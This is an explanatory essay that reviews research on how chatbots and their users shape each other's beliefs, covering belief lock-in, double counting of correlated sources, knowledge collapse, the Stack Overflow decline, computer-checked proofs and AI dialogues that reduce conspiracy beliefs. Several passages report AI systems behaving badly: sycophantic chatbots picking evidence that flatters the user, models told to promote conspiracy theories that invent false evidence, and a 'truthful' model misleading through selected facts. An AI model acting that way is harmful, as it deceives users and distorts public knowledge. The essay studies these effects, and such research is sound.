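An AI can mislead a user just by how it chooses evidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains that an agreeable AI picks examples that fit the user's hypothesis. If she takes them for a fair sample, each one makes her more confident without giving her any information about the world.

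Some evidence for this comes from outside simulations. In *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), Agnew and Lin analysed chat logs from people who had shown delusional thinking. A statistical model with influence in both directions fitted the logs much better than one in which the human was the main driver. People had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot had a longer-lasting effect on them. The largest effect over time was the chatbot's influence on its own later output. Because the study covered only people already known to have had delusional thinking, it can show how a false belief persists but not how often ordinary users acquire one.

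### Discounting the echo

The theorem assumes that users take the chatbot for an independent source. If they knew how much of its answer derived from people like them, they could correct for it. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, restate the standard formula for normally distributed errors. If *k* reports have errors with correlation ρ, they are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

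independent reports. At a correlation of 0.5, ten reports are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is ever worth more than 2. A user who applied this formula would gain little from hearing the same estimate again, and the exponential growth would not get started.

People seem to be bad at accounting for shared sources. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people neglected correlations between their sources, and in which one speaker repeating a statement could sound like many speakers, even to listeners who knew that the repetitions shared a source. Language models can have the same problem. After ordinary training on the task, Huang and colleagues' two small models responded to copied reports and new observations almost alike, even when told which reports were copies. The difference in their responses was only 3 to 7 percent of what it should have been. Training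 the models to use the information about copies raised this to 77 or 78 percent.

A blunt rule such as "count each source once" can also go wrong, as Shao and colleagues found when they gave it to four current models. Each test case had a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources with three reports each, and every report was right 65 percent of the time. Three agreeing reports from the same source provided as much evidence as one independent report if they were copies, 1.7 if their errors had a correlation of 0.3, and three if their errors were unrelated.

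When the errors were unrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the rule in all 744 cases, and their answers got worse by almost exactly as much as the rule would worsen the answers of a reader who had been right before. The rule also made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the errors were unrelated, but it improved them when the reports were copies.

Chatbot users face the same difficulty, and they aren't told the correlation. Someone who dismisses every answer as an echo avoids double counting but also discards any information the chatbot has from elsewhere. Knowing how the chatbot behaves may not be enough either. Chandra and colleagues repeated their simulation with a user who knew that the chatbot might be flattering her and reasoned correctly about how it would behave. She spiralled into false beliefs less often, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot. Restricting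 the chatbot to true statements also helped but didn't solve the problem, because it could still choose which truths to mention. Some simulated users spiralled even with both protections.

### Independent evidence and falling trust

In Qiu and colleagues' mathematical model, lock-in happens even though the chatbot has its own access to the facts and makes a fresh observation every round. Even if its observations were a hundred times as precise as a user's, confidence would still quadruple every two rounds at a trust of 0.2. Better evidence would make lock-in less harmful by bringing the early estimate closer to the truth, but evidence that came late would hardly change the estimate.

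The loop does break if the chatbot stops learning the answer from its users, so that λ₁ falls to zero. This is realistic for some questions. For example, a system that checks mathematical proofs by computer doesn't rely on what most people believe about the theorem. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking by users and capabilities that don't come from humans both work against lock-in, but they leave open how these forces would interact with the loop. This is a large gap, because the outcome may depend on the balance between these forces and the loop.

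Qiu and colleagues also extend their proof to trust that varies slowly over time, as long as the product stays above some constant greater than 1. If the product drops below 1, the lock-in reverses. Suppose trust falls from 0.2 to 0.05 after round 20, when each user is as confident as a million observations would justify. The inflated part of that confidence then halves every round and is almost gone 20 rounds later. Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as irreversible, but in their mathematical model it lasts only while trust stays high enough.

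It is unclear whether real people would lower their trust in the chatbot in time. In the traffic example, each user's own observations average 22 percent by round 20, while the chatbot still answers 35 percent. The simulated users never compare the two figures, but a real resident who drives through the centre every day might notice the discrepancy. However, the simulated users keep a perfect private record of what they have seen, whereas real people often forget where a belief came from and then have nothing to compare the chatbot's answer with.

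Qiu and colleagues call their study a first step and describe its evidence as preliminary, including the simulation and the analysis of real chat logs that accompany the theorem. They want future simulations to give participants new empirical evidence as well as the chatbot's view, because lock-in occurs only if people fail to take in such evidence.

### Older work on repetition and imitation

Economists described the double counting of opinions long before chatbots. In *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (2003), DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel studied people who fail to allow for repetition in what they hear. A person's influence in such a group depends on how well connected they are as well as on how accurate they are. The chatbot in the lock-in model is an extreme case because it is connected to every user. It observes the world no better than any of them, but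 with 101 participants and trust of 0.2, its own observations end up with about ten times the influence of any one user's.

Lock-in also resembles an information cascade, in which people sensibly ignore what they know and copy those who went before. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, explain it with people who decide in turn whether to adopt something. Each has a private hint that is right with probability *p* and can see the earlier decisions, but not the hints behind them. If the first two people adopt, the third should adopt too, even if her own hint is negative, because the two decisions together outweigh it. Her choice therefore tells the fourth person nothing new, and everyone after that is in the same position. The probability that the crowd ends up making the right choice is

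*p*(*p* + 1) / (2(1 − *p* + *p*²)).

If each hint is right 70 percent of the time, the crowd is right only 75 percent of the time, no matter how many people join it. If its members could see one another's hints, a large crowd would almost certainly be right.

In both cases a few early signals decide the outcome and later evidence goes unused. But people in a cascade reason correctly. They know that the imitators before them added no information, so they never become very confident, and a single public signal as informative as one person's private signal can be enough to break the cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that even a 10 percent chance that the facts have been redrawn is enough to make the next person follow her own signal again.

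Users in the lock-in model treat every imitator as an independent source of evidence. By round 20, at a trust of 0.2, a user's own observations together make up about one part in 52,000 of her belief, so one more piece of contrary evidence makes no noticeable difference.

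## The view that the loop reduces the supply of new knowledge

In the lock-in model, users keep collecting new evidence but stop learning from it. Other researchers worry that people will stop collecting it. If a chatbot already gives the resident a good estimate of how the charge would affect traffic, she has less reason to watch the roads herself. If she stops, her estimate may stay accurate for years, because the chatbot learned from people who did watch them. But she adds no independent evidence for other residents or later models to learn from, and the old evidence slowly goes out of date.

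### When only the common answers are cheap

In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) simulated a community of 25 people. Common ideas lie at the centre of a bell-shaped distribution and rare ones in its tails. In each of 100 rounds, each person can do thorough research, ask an AI or do neither. Research turns up an idea from anywhere in the distribution. Asking the AI takes less effort, but it only returns ideas within 0.75 standard deviations of the centre, which leaves out more than 40 percent of the distribution. The 100 most recent ideas make up public knowledge.

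In Peterson's model, people earn more the further their idea moves public knowledge toward the truth, so neglected ideas should become more attractive. However, people judge the value of research from past rewards and adjust slowly. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the final gap between public knowledge and the truth was 0.09 when AI cost as much as research, 0.22 when AI was 20 percent cheaper, and 0.40 when it was half the price.

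The narrowing gets steadily worse only under the further assumption that, every ten rounds, a new generation takes current public knowledge for everything there is to know, and the AI's limits shrink to match. Without new generations, the public loses the tails only once. The effect also depends on how much the AI leaves out, and is minimal if the AI covers everything within two standard deviations.

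Real users can also ask for what an AI tends to leave out. Peterson asked several models of the time what philosophers think human well-being depends on, and scored the names they gave on an index where 1 means every name appears equally often. Answers to the plain question scored 0.55. Asking about one region of the world at a time raised the score to 0.86, though some thinkers, such as Avicenna, hardly appeared under any wording.

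*Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (2023) reaches the more hopeful result that the variety of AI output never shrinks to zero if enough people want something unusual and can tell the AI so. If such people are rare, even they eventually settle for the standard answer, because steering the AI away from it takes more effort than it is worth. Developers who filter unusual views out of the training data could therefore remove the influence that keeps output varied.

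### How advice can replace learning

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, trace the problem to people's reasons for learning. In their mathematical model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of the case at hand, which is useless without the general knowledge. A doctor, for example, has to understand how diseases work as well as what is wrong with a particular patient.

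The effort of solving a problem can produce both a private benefit and public knowledge. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug repairs her own system, and if she writes up the solution, she helps others who run into the same bug. But she does all the work and gets almost none of the public benefit, so she decides how much effort to make based only on what the repair is worth to her. An AI that tells her how to fix her system removes much of her reason to investigate, but it doesn't write the public explanation that her investigation would have produced.

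General knowledge also decays, because the world changes. Diseases evolve and banks invent new financial products. Let *X* be the precision of general knowledge (defined as in the lock-in model), *A* the amount that people's efforts add in one period, and Σ² the amount of change in the world. Then

next *X* = 1 / (1/(*X* + *A*) + Σ²).

Suppose Σ² is 0.25. If *X* is 2 and people add 2, *X* is still 2 in the next period. If they add nothing, *X* falls to 1.33, then to 1, and after ten periods to 0.33.

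This decline reinforces itself because, with less general knowledge, a programmer is less able to use what she learns about her own system. Effort then brings less reward, so people put in less. Whether knowledge collapses depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1 percent.

The critical elasticity is 4. When general knowledge is scarce, halving it cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter and the reward for effort to about 71 percent. With an elasticity of 4, people then cut their effort to a quarter (0.71⁴), which is just enough to maintain the remaining knowledge. With an elasticity of 6, they cut it to an eighth, which is too little, so knowledge keeps declining.

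Below 4, general knowledge settles at a positive level, which is lower when the AI is more accurate. Above 4, a society keeps its general knowledge only if it starts above a tipping point, and otherwise loses all of it. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy, general knowledge falls to zero from any starting level.

An elasticity of 4 would be high, since a 10 percent drop in reward would reduce effort by about a third. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, note that no one has measured this crucial number. They expect people to reduce their effort less where curiosity, professional norms or an employer's rules keep them learning. Acemoglu and colleagues also mention that requiring a minimum number of years of medical training guarantees some effort from doctors.

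### Why welfare peaks at an intermediate accuracy

More accurate advice helps people directly, but each improvement helps less as the advice approaches perfection. Greater accuracy also reduces general knowledge, and each further loss hurts more as that knowledge becomes scarce. Beyond some level of accuracy, further improvements do more harm than good.

The table applies the equations to an example with an elasticity of 1, which has no tipping point. People benefit only if they get both the general and the personal part right. In the example, ten people pool what they learn, and each ignores the value of her own contribution to the pool.

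| Precision of AI advice | Effort compared with no AI | General part right | Personal part right | Average benefit minus cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 86% | 62% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 42% | 80% | 80% | 0.63 |
| 2 | 19% | 72% | 89% | 0.64 |
| 5 | 2% | 49% | 98% | 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.2% | 30% | 99.6% | 0.30 |

The example sets Σ² at 0.25, the cost of effort *e* at *e*²/2, and the precision of what people already know about their own case at 0.5. Each unit of effort adds one unit of precision to both kinds of knowledge. People do best when the advice has a precision between 1 and 2. At a precision of 8, they know almost everything about their own case but too little about the world to use that knowledge. Relying on the AI is still the best choice for each person, given what everyone else knows.

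Better pooling of human knowledge has no such drawback. If 100 people rather than ten share what they learn, the benefit at an AI precision of 5 rises from 0.48 to 0.76. The same effort informs more people, and the extra general knowledge makes effort more rewarding. AI could do some of this pooling itself. Acemoglu and colleagues find that, as AI advice becomes ever more accurate, this can preserve general knowledge only if pooling also improves fast enough.

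They also consider regulation when there is a tipping point. A regulator would first suspend AI advice until general knowledge recovered, then permanently cap the advice's accuracy. A summary by MIT's Stone Center, which published the paper, calls this two-phase policy necessary, but the paper says the suspension is unnecessary if general knowledge is plentiful to begin with. The cap would leave little room for error because, by the paper's formula for very large pools, the best accuracy is more than 80 percent of the accuracy that causes complete collapse. A cap 25 percent above the best accuracy would therefore cause that collapse.

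### Who would keep learning anyway

In the mathematical model, everyone lives for one period and learns only to improve their own decision. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real generations overlap, and that experienced people often teach, write and correct others for the sake of their reputation or their apprentices. AI advice doesn't remove those motives. A steady contribution from such people, however small, would stop general knowledge from falling to zero.

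The supply of new knowledge might still fall a lot. Today's experts also became experts by working through ordinary cases, and if AI handles those cases for novices, there may be fewer experts to replace the current ones.

People may also use the time they save to work on harder problems and publish what they find. Kallel and El Louadi say that if this happened systematically, the central mechanism would fail. Others may return to learning for themselves when advice fails. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation of Rogers' paradox, in which copying, though easier than learning, doesn't make a population better off because copiers find out nothing new. The paradox remained when an AI was added to copy from, but disappeared when people could learn for themselves after copying failed.

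The basic version of the model also leaves out new knowledge that AI produces. Acemoglu and colleagues add it in an extension, with examples such as game play and computer-checked proofs. Knowledge then falls to a low but positive level instead of collapsing completely, and that level may not be very low. In the example above, people without AI add about 2.7 units of general knowledge per period. An AI that added 1 unit per period would keep the general part right 79 percent of the time even if nobody made any effort.

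The extension holds the AI's contribution fixed while its advice improves, but the same progress is likely to improve both, and AI already produces important new proofs. If its contribution grew fast enough, more accurate AI would come with more general knowledge. This reply is strongest where results are easy to check. It is weaker for something like a forecast of traffic under a new road charge, which nobody can check without new traffic measurements.

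### What happened to Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, is a good place to test whether AI advice replaces public contributions. Answers posted there stay available for others to find, unlike the answers a programmer gets privately from ChatGPT. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared posts on Stack Overflow with posts on a Russian and a Chinese programming site, where users had limited access to ChatGPT, and on two mathematics sites, where ChatGPT was less capable.

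Six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, posting on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25 percent relative to the comparison sites. The average fall over the six months was 15 percent. New and expert users both posted less. The votes that posts received changed little, so the decline wasn't limited to low-quality posts.

Stack Overflow had been shrinking long before that, from about 110,000 posts a week in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) found 22 percent fewer answers after the release, but some of that fall would probably have happened anyway.

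The later decline is much larger. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2.27 million questions about 30 programming languages. By November 2025, the number of questions was about 80 percent below the pre-ChatGPT trend. In a sample of Python questions, basic questions fell from 33 to 7 percent of the total, while advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 percent.

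The number of advanced questions can fall even as their share of all questions rises. If Python questions also ended up 80 percent below their trend, there were about 96 percent fewer basic questions than expected and roughly a quarter fewer advanced ones. The lost basic questions may matter little for new knowledge, since they were concentrated in topics people had already discussed at length, but answers to advanced questions are more likely to contain something new.

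ChatGPT doesn't explain all of the decline on such sites. On a similar site for developers who use Ethereum, a blockchain platform, questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, and the typical wait for a first answer rose from 3.35 to 12.83 hours, according to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026). But the site's most established users had begun to withdraw before ChatGPT's release, and their share of accepted answers dropped from 53.5 percent in 2020 to 10.9 percent in 2022.

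### Why Reddit looks different

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice, on subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 hobby communities. They used the same six calendar months before and after ChatGPT's release. Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1 percent relative to those in the hobby communities, and the 95 percent confidence interval excludes a relative fall of more than 3.4 percent.

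They then repeated the analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, and often found apparent effects as large as the published ones. Communities for idle curiosity, such as one where people explain things in simple terms, lost 18 percent of their posts after the release, but they had already been losing 18 percent a year. Researchers who ignored this trend could easily have attributed the decline to ChatGPT.

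Six months may be too short for people to change their habits, so Ibrahim and Zaki also compared 2021–22 with 2024–25. Posts in the advice communities rose 24 percent relative to those in the hobby communities. Ibrahim and Zaki don't attribute this to ChatGPT, because Google had meanwhile signed a licensing deal with Reddit and added AI summaries to its search results. AI-written posts could have hidden a fall in human-written ones, but the AI-written share rose only 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones. A difference of about 5 points would have been needed to hide even the smallest decline that earlier research had reported for Reddit.

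Existing trends explain Stack Overflow's decline less convincingly. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues checked that Stack Overflow and the comparison sites had followed similar trends before the release. A loss of 18 percent a year would also add up to only 45 percent over three years, well short of the 80 percent that Han and colleagues found after allowing for the earlier trend. Programmers may have had more reason to switch, since they can often test a chatbot's answer by running the code. People may also come to Reddit for company as well as information. Ibrahim and Zaki report that *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* found no decline even in Reddit's communities for software developers.

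Counts of public posts can't show whether people are discovering less. Kallel and El Louadi note that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis. A programmer who fixes a bug with a chatbot may still discover something, and the conversation can be used to train a later model. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that the company running the chatbot then owns the record, and other programmers and rival developers can't learn from it.

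## The view that the loop can correct human error

The loop can carry corrections through the same steps as mistakes. Suppose a resident expects a congestion charge to cut traffic by 40 percent, and a chatbot tells her about cities where similar charges cut it by only half as much. If she accepts the lower figure and repeats it, the next model can learn from a better forecast. For this to happen, the model's answers must contain some independent evidence, and people must adopt more of what is right than of what is wrong, but the model can still make some errors.

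### What a little independent evidence does

Suppose people on average put some quantity at 40 when the true value is 100. They give weight 0.5 to the model and 0.5 to their starting view. The model draws 80 percent of its answer from what people currently think and 20 percent from independent evidence, which points to 100. Its first answer is

0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 100 = 52,

and people move halfway toward it, to 46. The next model learns from people who now say 46, so it answers 56.8 and moves them to 48.4. The steps keep shrinking, and belief settles at 50.

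If *a* is the weight on the model and *e* is the share of independent evidence in its answers, the loop eventually closes this fraction of the gap between the starting view and the truth:

*ae* / (1 − *a* + *ae*).

In the example that is one sixth of 60 points. Other values give quite different results.

| Weight on the model, *a* | Independent share, *e* | After 1 turn | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
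| 0.5 | 0% | 40 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 46 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 64 | 67 |
| 0.9 | 20% | 51 | 79 |

High trust causes the trouble in the lock-in model, but it helps here. Raising the weight on the AI model from 0.5 to 0.9 does more good in the long run than quadrupling its share of independent evidence. But by the same arithmetic, if the outside source wrongly pointed to 10, belief would settle at 35.

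If people forget their starting view, the gap shrinks by a tenth every turn, and belief eventually reaches 100, or 10 if the source is wrong.

In Qiu and colleagues' lock-in model, new evidence also arrives every round but counts for less and less, whereas in the example here it always makes up 20 percent of the answer.

Correction depends on an outside test of truth, such as a measurement or a proof. Without one, *e* is zero and belief stays at 40. Belief also stays at 40 if people ignore the model. People's corrected views must then enter the text that later models learn from. If those models keep learning from old text that gives 40, they keep answering 52, and belief stops at 46.

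People must also be able to recognise bad answers. Suppose the outside evidence is right on half of all questions and points to 0 on the rest. A good answer moves people from 40 to 46 and a bad one moves them from 40 to 36, so the average gain is 1 point. If people could recognise and ignore the bad answers, the average gain would be 3 points.

### Computer-checked proofs as an outside test

Mathematics has the strictest outside test. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks the logic of a proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that mathematicians skip obvious steps when they write for each other, but Lean requires every step. Writing out the full proof can expose mistakes that human readers missed.

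The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its original proof takes up about 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which rewrote the proof in Lean in 24 days. Most of the problems they found in the published articles were minor, such as typographical errors, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses, but Axiom also had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record.

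The most substantial error was in the proof of the unbalanced group theorem, on which the classification of finite simple groups depends. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that Axiom found counterexamples to a claim that the 1986 proof relied on. The theorem is still true, and Axiom found a new proof. Mathematicians had reached the right conclusion through a faulty argument, and the fault remained for 40 years. A model that only averaged their opinions would have confirmed the theorem without finding the mistake.

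Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Stated in Lean for all "natural numbers", it is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In Axiom's project, about 5,600 lines of definitions determine the meaning of the theorem. Xena considers the success of the proof the strongest evidence that these definitions are right.

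The written version of a proof can also differ from the version that was checked. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives several examples in which AI changed the argument while translating a written proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Lean can then accept the formal proof while the written one still contains a mistake. This matters for the belief loop because most people read the written version, and a later model may train on it too.

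OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 shows how an unchecked error can spread. About 290 came with Lean code, though in around 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. A sign error soon led OpenAI to withdraw three papers that had no Lean code. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing the proofs in some.

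### Machine discoveries that people keep

In the board game Go, players can test a strategy by seeing whether it wins. AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol, developed its strategies by playing millions of games against a copy of itself, and the results gave it evidence it couldn't have got from human opinion. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people have played significantly better since learning from such programs.

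They then ran an experiment with 1,155 people to find out when people keep using a machine's discovery after the machine is gone. Players chose ten moves through a network of links worth between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach the most valuable links, but people tend to avoid losses and rarely try it.

The researchers set up 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half the groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were programs that had practised on 1,000 networks. Players in each later generation saw the average scores of five players from the generation before, chose one to learn from and copied that player's moves. They knew that some of the earlier players might be machines, but not which ones.

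In the groups without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the best strategy. In all 15 groups with machines, the strategy passed through the social loop to at least one person in the next generation, and nine groups kept it until the end, three generations after anyone had seen a machine play. About 30 to 50 percent of the people in each generation of these groups could describe the strategy in words, so they had understood it as well as copied it.

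Visible scores probably explain much of the success, because 87 percent of players chose to learn from the highest scorer they could see. A person who reads two conflicting traffic forecasts has no such scores to compare. Even with visible scores, six of the 15 groups lost the strategy.

Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's discovery lasts if people would struggle to find it themselves but can easily learn it and see that it works better. They contrast Go with AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can. Scientists use its predictions, but it hasn't given them new intuitions about how proteins fold. People can therefore benefit from a machine's predictions without learning anything that would help them do the task without it.

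### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a hard test of whether people accept corrections from AI, because many psychologists thought that believers would resist any evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. A chatbot based on GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic with it. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect persisted two months later.

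*Science* published an expression of concern about the paper in 2026. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern* explains that the researchers applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error added extra rows to the public dataset. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026 include 2,044 people in the main analyses and still show a fall of about 20 percent. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

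In *Just the Facts* (2026), the same three researchers, Costello, Pennycook and Rand, ran two experiments with 2,193 people to find out why the dialogues work. In the first experiment, belief fell by 10.9 points on a scale of 0 to 100 after the standard dialogue. It fell by 9 to 14 points when the AI aimed only to inform, gave replies half as long, took part in an open debate or had its persuasive goal disclosed in advance. When the AI had to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments, belief fell by only 3.8 points. The experiment was too small to reliably detect differences from the standard dialogue of less than about 6 points, so some of the other changes may have small effects.

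The second experiment used a newer model, GPT-5.2. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a dialogue and 11.8 after a single message that addressed the person's own reasons, compared with 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated topic. If the AI's position counts as zero belief, people gave the dialogue a weight of about 0.16. With that weight and 20 percent independent evidence, belief in the worked example would settle at 42 instead of 50. But people may have many conversations, and one strong argument may matter more than an average one.

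A separate team studied belief in conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found that talking to a chatbot reduced this belief by 7.9 points relative to a control group. When they told participants that the chatbot was a human, belief fell by 13.8 points, although they had expected the AI label to be more persuasive. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found no meaningful difference between the AI and human labels for conspiracy theories in general. Neither result suggests that people changed their minds because they defer to machines.

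People sometimes don't accept a correction because they misunderstand it. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people to rate claims before and after reading an AI response. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Surprisingly often, people moved away from the AI's view, in many cases because they had misread which position it took.

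The chatbots in the conspiracy experiments passed on what investigators, scientists and historians had already written, which was new to many of the believers. This evidence was also independent, provided that earlier chatbots hadn't influenced the people who wrote it. The loop can therefore spread what the best-informed people already know, even while the supply of new knowledge shrinks.

### Getting corrections back into the record

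Someone who changes her mind in a private chat affects later models only if developers train on the chat or she writes something different afterwards. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested the second route in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Their 1,272 participants, who were uncertain about a conspiracy theory, wrote a mock social media post about it before and after talking to an AI, and said how likely they would be to share the post.

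After an AI argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2 points. When the AI argued for the theory, people's willingness to promote it rose by less than 9 points with each of the four models tested. The researchers suggest that people take more care over public claims because sharing a falsehood could hurt their reputation. If real posts follow the same pattern, an AI's corrections would enter public writing more readily than its mistakes. But the participants never posted anything, and attitudes may be different in a community where most people believe the theory.

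AI fact-checking on social platforms makes corrections public from the start. On X, people can tag the chatbot Grok under a post to ask whether the post is true, and Grok usually replies there within seconds. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count of 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity, another AI service, between February and September 2025. Some users tagged the bot to mock the post's author rather than to express real doubt.

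*Fact-check?* reports that Grok-3 agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time in a test on 188 posts. *Asking Grok* (2026) reports 54.5 percent for what appears to be the same test. The professionals agreed with each other only slightly more often, 59.3 percent of the time. Grok may have been about as accurate as they were, or it may have made different mistakes. If even professionals disagree this often, ordinary readers will have trouble telling which of Grok's answers are wrong.

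Few people see Grok's replies on X. *Asking Grok* found that the median reply got 44 impressions, probably because nearly 80 percent of the requests were replies within existing threads. Community Notes, which are corrections that users write and rate, arrive later but appear prominently on the post itself. A crawler could still collect Grok's replies, but few people will see them and repeat them.

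Science has a formal procedure for withdrawing false claims, but retractions often fail to reach readers and models. *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns* (2025) describes a test in which ChatGPT 4o-mini evaluated 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful studies 30 times each. None of its 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error.

That was a small, older model, but *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (McIntosh and Agrawal, 2026) reports the same problem with ChatGPT in October 2026. Asked for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste, ChatGPT recommended a paper without mentioning that the journal had retracted it in 2017. People make this mistake too, and 19 of the paper's 94 citations came after the retraction. The original claim remains in every article that cited it, while the retraction notice is a single page that readers of those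 articles may not see.

### Which subjects meet the conditions

The conditions for correction are easiest to meet in arithmetic and hardest in disputes about values.

| Subject | Outside test | Visibility of errors | Uptake | Return to the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Anyone can redo the sum | High | Easy | Easy |
| Medicine | Trials and patient outcomes | Low for most patients | Moderate | Slow, as retractions show |
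| History | Documents and physical remains | Depends on access to sources | Moderate | Possible, but old versions survive |
| Politics | Only for factual claims | Often disputed | Lower if the AI seems biased | Uneven |
| Values | None that all sides accept | Unclear what counts as an error | Possible, but in any direction | Possible, but in any direction |

In medicine, a patient who recovers after following bad advice may credit the advice, although she would have recovered anyway. A trial that compares many patients can expose the error, but it may take years, which may be too late to help her. A model can pass on the result only after someone publishes it.

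Historians can't rerun the past, so they depend on surviving evidence. A chatbot can still correct a false claim about the assassination of John F. Kennedy by pointing to documents the believer hasn't read. It is less useful when an event's records are lost or when most accounts copy one unreliable witness.

In politics, people may reject a correction because of its source. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which researchers warned people about political bias before they talked to a chatbot. The stronger of two warnings made people less likely to call the chatbot persuasive and reduced their trust in AI chatbots generally. Such a warning protects people from a biased model but also makes it harder for an accurate one to correct them.

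Disagreements about values often contain factual claims that evidence can correct. The resident may call the charge unfair because she thinks most drivers are poor, and a survey could show that they aren't. But she may simply care more about commuters than about clean air. Even if such questions have right answers, a developer can't find them by measurement, so there is no equivalent of the 100 that belief moves toward in the worked example. The loop can still shift opinion on these questions, but nobody can show that the shift is a correction.

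### Using the same persuasive power to mislead

An AI that can talk people out of a false belief may also be able to talk them into one. In their first three experiments, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had versions of GPT-4o argue for or against conspiracy theories that people were uncertain about. The table shows how far average belief moved on the 100-point scale.

| Version of GPT-4o | AI argued against the theory | AI argued for it |
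|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Standard | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| Standard, with instructions to argue truthfully | −11.0 | +4.6 |

When the AI wasn't instructed to be truthful, falsehood was about as persuasive as truth on average. People rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger than the accurate one's, which suggests that they don't easily notice errors during a conversation. However, truth was more likely to produce large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for it.

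The mistakes were also reversible. After the misleading conversation in the first experiment, another instance of the AI told participants which of its claims had been false. Belief then fell 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. Outside an experiment, though, someone would have to know about the deception and reach the people who had been deceived.

Defenders of the hopeful view can reply that developers can train models to be accurate and test whether they are. An instruction to argue truthfully cut the misleading effect by about two thirds and left the correcting effect almost unchanged. Part of the reduction came from the 15 percent of conversations in which the AI didn't promote the theory, often because it began listing facts and ended up arguing against the theory.

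The fourth experiment showed large differences between companies' models. The researchers told each model to promote the theory and allowed it to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points, and between 41 and 89 percent of their claims were false. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. This shows that developers can build a model that stays accurate under such instructions, but most of these developers hadn't.

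An AI can still mislead people with true statements, as Chandra and colleagues' simulation suggested. The truthful version of GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points. Most of its claims were correct, so a fact-checker who examined them one by one might find little to object to.

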